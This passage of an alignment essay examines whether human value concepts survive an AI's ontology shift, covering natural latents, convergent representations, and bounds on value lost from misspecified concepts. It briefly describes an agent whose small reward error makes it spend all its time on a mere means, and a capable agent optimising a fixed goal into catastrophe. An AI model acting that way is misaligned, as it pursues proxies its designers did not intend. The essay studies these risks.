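The AI should therefore aim at the real thing behind a person's concept, but that thing may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts that person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but its own model contains no ghosts to make happy. The concept "tree" is more likely to carry over. Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice the pattern and find it useful.

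One reply to the essay argues against settling these cases with a general method imposed from outside. People have plenty of experience of valuing things that turned out not to exist, so an AI should learn how they would, on reflection, want it to handle such cases. This seems sensible for ghosts, but the AI would still need some way to tell which concepts are like "ghost" and which are like "tree".

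### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical account of the safer kind of concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same environment. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's model contains the information in one of her latent variables, Λ, however his model works inside. Both of them observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem makes two assumptions:

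- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation:** once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. Bob's own latent variable does the same job in his model.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λ also meets a third condition:

- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

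A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions of the gas. Temperature satisfies redundancy because either region alone is enough to estimate it very precisely. It satisfies mediation because the molecules move chaotically, so someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

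The theorem holds because, in Bob's model, X₁ and X₂ are related only through his latent variable, so any information that both carry must also be in that variable. Both carry Λ, so Bob's variable contains Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. The theorem allows this, since once he knows X₁, he learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ alone must be enough to work out Λ. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₂ alone must be enough too.

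If the mediation and redundancy conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the size of the errors with Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side will almost certainly win both batches. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the winner of the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. Their result implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

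A variable that fails the redundancy condition may still translate into Bob's actual model, but Alice can't be sure of it for every model he might have. Everyday concepts are also more complicated than temperature. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that concepts such as cars and trees combine several natural latents, and presents the theorem as a foundation for describing them.

### When the new model predicts something different

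Agents usually change their ontology because the new one predicts better, so the old and new models must disagree about something, which is a problem for the agreement condition. The defence in the discussion of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* is that the models need to agree only about the parts of the world in question.

The caloric theory of heat and the kinetic theory that replaced it make the same predictions about two thermometers at opposite ends of a heated room, so the concept of temperature can carry over. They disagree about whether drilling can go on producing heat forever. The householder's wish for a warm room didn't depend on that disagreement, but her worry about taking more than her share did, because it assumed a fixed stock of heat.

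Nobody can be certain in advance which predictions will survive, but there is good reason for confidence about everyday matters, because scientists reject a new theory if it can't reproduce what people already observe. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system still had to explain why it appears to rise each morning. Arbital compares rescuing a utility function to this rule, which philosophers call saving the phenomena. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can check a theory against the sky, while no similar observation would show that someone had translated "fairness" correctly.

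### Do shared concepts come from the world or the data?

A more optimistic view is that most minds will end up with similar concepts anyway. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, is that the physical world can be summarized in certain simple ways, that people's everyday concepts are those summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn them. If so, an AI would already have most of the concepts people use to state their values.

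Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that different AI models can develop similar representations, even when one learns from text and another from images. A few studies suggest that the similarity grows as models become more capable. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

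*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that the models are converging but rejects the philosophical conclusion. The mathematics behind the hypothesis compares only the relations within each model, and the models converge on a statistic about which things occur together in the source of the data. Other critics add that people produced nearly all of that data. People photograph what interests them, with cameras built to record the light that human eyes can see, and they write mostly about things on a human scale. Two models may share a concept of dogs because people photograph and write about dogs so much. Satellite images and medical scans would add variety, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them.

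Some critics argue that even temperature is only a useful summary at one scale, with no special status in nature. In a simple gas, it corresponds to the average energy of the moving molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Their argument doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only whichever observables the two agents share.

The critics' explanation may be nearly as reassuring about human values as the one they reject. Almost everything that people value is on a human scale, and an AI that learned about friendship from human writing would have the concept whether or not an alien would. But this depends on how developers train the AI. One that learned mainly from its own experiments on molecules might not form the concept.

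### Is a questionnaire factor a natural latent?

Wentworth and Lorell say their conditions might help justify factor models in psychology, among other models, but they don't test one. A made-up questionnaire shows how such a test might work.

Suppose the questionnaire measures benevolence, every question has a loading of 0.7, and X₁ and X₂ are a person's answers to its two halves. Psychologists who use a factor model already assume mediation, since only the factor is supposed to link the answers. Redundancy demands more, because either half alone must reveal a person's position. If each half has n questions, the share of the variation in the factor that it accounts for is

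0.49n / (1 + 0.49(n − 1))

where 0.49 is the square of the loading. If positions and errors follow bell curves, the results are:

| Questions in each half | Share of the variation accounted for | People placed on the wrong side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 25% |
| 3 | 74% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 10% |
| 50 | 98% | 5% |

Psychologists' questionnaires often have only a few questions for each value, so they fall well short of redundancy. Adding questions helps, but fifty questions about benevolence would start to repeat each other. Answers to two questions about lending money, for example, would be related for reasons unrelated to benevolence in general, so mediation would fail.

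If a questionnaire did meet both conditions, the theorem would guarantee that any other model explaining why a person's two sets of answers go together, even one that described only brain cells, contains that person's position on the factor. But this position is a fact about the person, so it can supply at most the weight they give to a value. An agent choosing between outcomes must also know how much of the value each outcome contains, which is a fact about the world that it has to translate separately.

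In a hypothetical village, people differ in how much they care whether their ancestors' spirits are content. Two long sets of questions each measure this almost perfectly, so the factor is close to a natural latent. The villagers then come to believe that there are no spirits. The factor still summarises their old answers, and it may still predict who visits the graves, but it can't be used to rank two futures by how content the spirits are. The villagers have always wanted a warm house equally, so no factor represents warmth, but that concept carries over easily.

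A clear factor in a survey is therefore weak evidence that the value behind it would survive an ontology shift. The shift could also change people's answers, as it probably would for villagers who stop believing in spirits. The old and new models would then disagree about the observables as well.

### Pain and health under a physical description

A purely physical description of a person includes cells, chemicals and electrical signals, but not pain or health. Applying the same conditions informally gives some idea of which value concepts would carry over to such a description.

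The concept of pain carries over fairly well. A man who burns his hand pulls it away and says it hurts. The pain explains why the movement and the complaint go together, and an observer can usually infer the pain from either one. A model that explained both in physical terms should therefore contain something much like pain, and an agent using that model could still recommend anaesthetics.

Unusual cases are harder. Amputees can feel pain in a missing limb, so pain can't simply be a signal from damaged tissue. A few people with brain injuries say that they feel pain but don't mind it, which suggests that the old concept combined a sensation with its unpleasantness. An agent that wants to reduce pain must decide which of the two matters. Most people would probably choose the unpleasantness, but physics doesn't determine that choice, or which animals or programs feel pain. Some philosophers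 also doubt that any physical description could capture how pain feels.

Health fails the redundancy condition. A doctor can't tell how well someone's kidneys work by testing their eyesight, so no single part of the body shows how healthy the whole person is. The theorem doesn't guarantee, then, that the concept of health will carry over. Yet it has survived a large ontology shift. For centuries, European physicians thought of health as a balance between four fluids (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile) and bled patients to restore it. Medicine eventually abandoned the theory, but people still wanted to breathe easily, walk without pain and live a long time.

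Doctors can now describe each of these in terms of organs and cells. The description is long, and it needs a standard of good functioning that physics doesn't provide. For example, somebody has to decide whether weak muscles at eighty are an illness or normal ageing. Health carries over as a collection of narrower concepts, and only a patient who had valued balanced fluids for their own sake would have lost something.

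### Personal identity and the soul

In daily life, several signs of personal identity go together. A woman's friends can recognise her on Friday by her face, her memories or her character. All three identify her as the woman they met on Monday, so nobody has to say which sign makes her the same person.

A physical description allows cases in which the signs of personal identity, such as body and memories, point to different people. Suppose a machine could record the structure of a woman's body and build a duplicate with the same memories. Her question "Will I be alive tomorrow?" would no longer have a single answer, because one future person would have her original body but two would have her memories. This is a problem for a selfish agent, which needs to know which future people are itself, and Dai counts selfishness among the values that face this kind of crisis. The old concept of identity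 still works for humans, who have no such machine, but a computer program that can copy itself would need a new concept immediately.

The soul is the hardest of the four concepts to carry over. Many believers understand it as an immaterial part of a person that survives death, and they may well deny that a physical description could be complete. But for someone who accepts that it is complete, nothing in the description corresponds to the soul, just as nothing corresponds to the ghosts whose happiness someone might value.

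Part of the concept of a soul can carry over, because people have also used it to explain conscience and character, and both have some basis in the brain. A woman who looked after her soul by trying to be honest and kind can carry on much as before. But a widow who prays for her husband's soul wants him to be at peace now, and no physical state of the world would satisfy that wish. She could decide to honour his memory instead, but that would be a new aim.

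Losing a concept can also change the importance of the values that remain. Suppose a man puts the salvation of his soul above everything else and considers other goods only to break ties. If he stops believing in the soul, those other goods become his whole goal. Sceptics doubt that anyone ranks values so strictly, since religious people often do things they think God forbids. For most believers, salvation is probably one value among many, and without it the others would keep roughly the same weight.

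## How many concepts must carry over on each view?

A believer who gives up the idea of a soul may still value health, friendship and honesty. How much of his old goal he has lost depends on how many of his value concepts carried over and how much each mattered.

Suppose an agent drops every value concept that fails to carry over, then brings about the best outcome according to the rest. The number of concepts that must carry over is the smallest number that keeps this outcome worth a stated share, such as 90%, of what the agent could have achieved with all its concepts.

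### Lists of equal values

In the budget example, where each good is worth the square root of the resources it receives, an agent left with c of its k concepts keeps √(c/k) of the maximum if the goods add. To keep a share s, it therefore needs

c ≥ s² × k

rounded up to a whole number. For 90%, s² is 0.81. If the goods multiply, the agent needs the whole list. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that each concept has an independent 99% chance of carrying over.

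| Concepts on the list | Needed if the goods add | Needed if the goods multiply | Chance that all carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| 19 | 16 | 19 | 83% |
| 100 | 81 | 100 | 37% |

If the total worth is the sum of equally important goods, a long list is safer than a short one. Suppose each concept has an independent 90% chance of carrying over, and the agent must keep more than 80% of the worth. An agent with two goods must keep both, which has a probability of 81%. An agent with a hundred goods can lose up to nineteen, so its probability of success is 99.8%. If the goods multiply instead, losing any one of them loses all the worth, and the probability that all hundred carry over is about 1 in 38,000.

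The number of concepts that must carry over also depends on how much of the worth is to be kept. Keeping half takes 25 of 100 concepts, and keeping 99% takes 99.

The square root is a choice too. If each good is worth the amount it receives raised to the power a, with a between 0 and 1, the agent needs

c ≥ s^(1/(1 − a)) × k

When a is 0.9, extra units of a good lose little of their value, so the agent can move resources from lost goods to surviving ones while losing little worth. It needs only 35 of 100 concepts to keep 90% of the worth. When a is close to 0, the first small amount of each good provides nearly all its worth, so the agent needs about 90.

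### Unequal weights and shared parts

Real values are unlikely to matter equally. Suppose three of ten goods have a weight of 5 and the other seven have a weight of 1. If the goods add, with square-root returns, the best plan gives each good resources in proportion to the square of its weight. The share of the worth that survives is then

√(squared weights that carry over / all squared weights)

The squares add up to 82, and the three heavy goods account for 75 of that. Those three concepts alone keep 96% of the worth. If one of them fails, the other nine concepts, including the two remaining heavy goods, keep only 83%. Whether enough concepts carry over therefore depends on which ones they are, as well as how many.

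The concepts that matter most can also change with circumstances. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it, divided by the amount of available resources the increase uses up. They prove that a robot whose goal contains only the most sensitive attributes makes the world better at first, provided it doesn't waste resources.

In their website example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its score. If revenue scores 3, engagement 4, and diversity and well-being 6 each, the sensitivities are 1/6, 1/8, 1/12 and 1/12. Pursuing only revenue and engagement would therefore improve the site for a while. If all four scores were 5, the sensitivities would be equal, and pursuing any two attributes at the expense of the others would make the site worse.

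If a missing good can fall far enough below zero, the agent may need every concept even though the goods add.

Concepts that share parts can also fail together. Suppose every concept on a list depends on "person", which has a 99% chance of carrying over, and nothing else can go wrong. The whole list then has a 99% chance of carrying over, whether it has two concepts or a hundred. If the goods multiply, this is much better than the 37% chance for a hundred independent concepts. The shared part makes things worse if the goods add, because it creates a 1% chance of losing all hundred concepts, whereas independent failures would almost never remove even twenty.

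### Small errors in every concept

An agent might instead keep all its concepts and get each of them slightly wrong. Suppose it spends 20% too much on half the goods and 20% too little on the other half. If the goods add, with square-root returns, it keeps

(√1.2 + √0.8) / 2 = 99.5%

of the worth, however long the list is. If they multiply, each pair of goods keeps 1.2 × 0.8, or 96%, of its worth. The total is then 96% of the maximum for two goods, 82% for ten and 13% for a hundred.

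In such cases, the number of concepts that carry over is a poor guide to how much value is lost. If a concept counts as carried over only when the agent gets it right to within 10%, none of these concepts has carried over, yet an agent that values the sum of its separate goods has lost almost nothing.

Small errors do little harm in this example because the agent responds to them with small changes of plan. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a case where a small error can lead to a large change. An agent chooses how to divide its time among different situations, and the possible divisions form a geometric shape. The reward sets a direction, and the agent picks the point of the shape furthest in that direction. If the shape has corners, a small error in the reward can turn the direction enough to move the agent from one corner to another, so that it spends all its time on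 something that was only a means to its real goal.

### What a simplified picture of the world can cost

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, have proved limits on how much reward a program can lose by using a simplified model. A new ontology, like a simplified model, may treat as identical some situations that the old one distinguished, so the problems are similar, though these results don't concern ontology shifts in human values.

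Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study an agent that merges similar states of its environment before it plans. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. An action's long-run value is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the agent then acts as well as possible. If the agent merges states only when the long-run value of every action differs by at most ε between them, then

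loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

When γ is 0.9, the most an agent can earn is 10, and an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2. When γ is 0.99, the most it can earn is 100, but the same ε limits the loss only to 200, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of concepts or states. The number of states does matter if the agent merges states because they have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to other states. With S states, the bound becomes

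loss ≤ 2ε × (1 + γ(S − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

With 100 states and a γ of 0.9, ε must be about 900 times smaller than before to limit the loss to 2. The number of states also doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so ten concepts distinguish 1,024 states and nineteen distinguish 524,288. So the length of the list matters much more to an agent that compares descriptions than to one that can tell directly whether its choices would be as good as before.

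Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, compare a detailed model of an epidemic with a coarse one that merges small communities into larger ones. The agent must decide which community to lock down. Two numbers measure the errors of translation:

- The reward discrepancy, s, is the most that translation distorts the results of any action.
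- The consistency error, e, compares two ways of predicting an action's results in coarse terms. One can simulate the action in the detailed model and translate the results, or translate the action and simulate it in the coarse model. The largest gap between the two is e.

Dyer and colleagues prove that the coarse version of the best detailed action is at most 2(s + e) worse than the coarse model's best action. The same reasoning works in the other direction. An action's average result differs by at most s + e between the models, so an agent that chooses the coarse model's best action loses at most 2(s + e), as measured in the detailed model.

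The number of concepts doesn't appear in this bound either, although a longer list gives more chances for a large error. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the errors may be unknown in practice, and an agent that has just changed its ontology probably wouldn't know it.

A poor translation between models can be worse than none. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) reports a simulation in which one agent translated its actions from a detailed model into a coarse one, with a consistency error of about 0.23. Over 500 choices, it did significantly worse than an agent that learned in the coarse model from scratch.

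### A bound that grows with the number of concepts

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give a bound that does depend on the number of concepts, which they call features. Suppose d features describe each action, and some weighted sum of the features gives the action's worth to within ε. The learner doesn't know the weights, so it has to try actions and see what they are worth. It can find an action whose shortfall from the best is no more than about

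2ε × (1 + √(2d))

The guaranteed gap from the best action is 6ε for two features, 11ε for ten, 14ε for nineteen and 30ε for a hundred. The learner needs to try at most 4d log log d + 16 actions, which is about 630 for a hundred features, however many actions there are. With a hundred features, guaranteeing a gap only slightly larger than ε can take over 100,000 trials in the worst case.

The square root of d appears in the limit on the loss because the agent has to learn the weights from a few trials. An agent that already knew the weights would lose at most 2ε, whatever the number of features. After an ontology shift, an agent might have to ask people to rate outcomes to learn how much each new concept matters. A longer list of concepts would then reduce its accuracy, though the limit for a hundred concepts is only about five times the limit for two.

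Lattimore and colleagues note that ε doesn't grow with the number of features in this way if one judges a learner by its average error on cases like those it learned from. The difficulty arises when the learner must guarantee a good choice, because it then has to be right about every action.

These bounds describe the worst case, and an agent with badly wrong estimates may still choose well. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a "robust region" of problems in which standard learning methods succeed even though the features describe the rewards poorly. There, the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero as it makes more choices. In an invented example, three futures are worth 60, 50 and 5 points, and an agent scores them at 90, 20 and 10. Its scores are off by up to 30 points, but it still picks the best future.

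Good choices in a single setting are therefore weak evidence that an agent's concepts are accurate, but the evidence gets stronger as the agent chooses well in more settings. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), an agent that stays close to the best possible result as its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best result, the error in its model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

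### Counting bits instead of concepts

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures how much information about human preferences a goal must contain, instead of how many concepts. It considers a designer who gives a very capable agent a fixed goal and wants the result to stay above a safety threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, the goal needs at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the designer's preferences. D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The other factor, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the goal must in effect include a long list of safe alternatives, about 1/p of them.

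Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

The proof assumes that the worth of each outcome is independent of the worth of any other. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes, but the worth of each group is still independent of the others. Human values are related across outcomes, since somebody who objects to pain in one future will object to it in nearly all. In the game with a hundred switches, 300 bits are enough to specify the worth of 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, because each weight applies to half of them. The bound therefore fits an agent that still has its value concepts less well than one that has lost them and has to learn about each outcome separately.

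The bound also assumes that the agent optimises without restraint. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, some goal with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the designer limits the agent's capabilities enough.

### Four readings of a short list

The claim that people have only a few basic values can mean at least four things, and the number of concepts that must carry over depends partly on which is meant. The examples in this table are invented. As before, 90% of the original worth must be preserved, and each concept has an independent 99% chance of carrying over.

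| Reading | Example | Needed if the values add | Needed if they multiply | Chance that enough carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions taken literally | Two values | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Headings that rest on other concepts | Ten headings with five concepts each | 45 | 50 | 92% if they add, 61% if they multiply |
| Generators | Seven elements that form 127 values | 7 | 7 | 93% |
| A pointer to human judgement | "Human" and "endorse" | 2 | 2 | 98% |

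If two dimensions were themselves the things people value, an agent would need only two concepts. Neither Schwartz nor the founders of moral foundations theory claim this. Sidgwick came closer, since he thought that only pleasure is good in itself. The count of two leaves out anything everyone values equally, which surveys can't detect, and any concepts needed to define the dimensions. If people really have nineteen equal values that add, an agent that relied on this reading and kept only two of them would achieve √(2/19), or 32%, of the possible worth. With a hundred values, it would achieve 14%.

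Schwartz's theory fits the second reading better, because he treats his ten values as headings that cover many narrower ones. Frankena's idea of excellence has a similar structure, with separate standards for each activity. In the table's example, if the values add, nine headings must carry over with all five of their concepts each, for a total of 45 concepts.

The loss also depends on which concepts fail. The agent loses 5% of the worth if five concepts fail under one heading, but 29% if they fail under five different headings. Some headings may be less affected by a failure. Health, for example, can carry over as a collection of narrower concepts even if a few of them are lost. If all fifty concepts were equal goods in their own right, 41 would be enough.

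Curry and colleagues hold something like the third reading for morality, since their seven kinds of cooperation can combine into 127 values. An agent that rebuilt its values from these seven elements would need all seven, even if the values add. Losing one element would remove every combination that includes it, leaving 63 values. If all 127 values are equally important, the agent would keep √(63/127), or 70%, of the worth. It would keep 93% if it instead lost one of seven separate values.

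If the agent instead translated the 127 values one by one, it would need 103 of them. Friendship might then carry over even if reciprocity did not. The count of seven also leaves out local details, such as which child inherits the farm, and the rule for combining elements.

The fourth reading replaces the list with an instruction to do what humans would endorse. Yudkowsky's side allows a short instruction of this kind, since the complexity thesis excludes only "non-meta" solutions. The agent can then let people translate other concepts. For example, if it concludes that souls don't exist, it can ask the widow what she wants now.

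The pointer depends entirely on "human" and "endorse", because the goal means nothing if either concept fails to carry over. Whether it works better than translating each value directly depends on how values combine. Suppose each concept has a 99% chance of carrying over. If a hundred values multiply, an agent that translates them directly has a 37% chance of keeping them all, and a pointer does as well even if each of its two concepts has only a 61% chance. If the values add, and every concept again has a 99% chance, direct translation is almost certain to keep at least 90% of the worth, while the pointer still has a 2% chance of failing completely.

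"Human" meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent fairly well, if they are applied informally. A face, a skeleton or a DNA sample is enough to identify a human being, although a digital copy of a person would be a harder case. "Endorse" meets them less well, because what people say, what they choose and what they would want after long reflection often differ. The people the agent consults may also be going through the same ontology shift, and may not yet know what they want.

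Consulting people also takes time. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how many messages agents must exchange before they probably agree, to within ε, on the expected value of each of M objectives. For one human and one AI, the upper limit grows in line with

M × D + M³ / (ε²δ²)

Here D is the number of possible states in the largest task, and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to agree. Going from ten objectives to a hundred multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 1,000. This limit applies to ideally rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi finds that agreement can take exponentially longer when agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy. If the AI had to discuss every human value in this way, it would need the long list that the pointer was meant to avoid. It could shorten the discussion by asking only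 about the values that its next decision affects.
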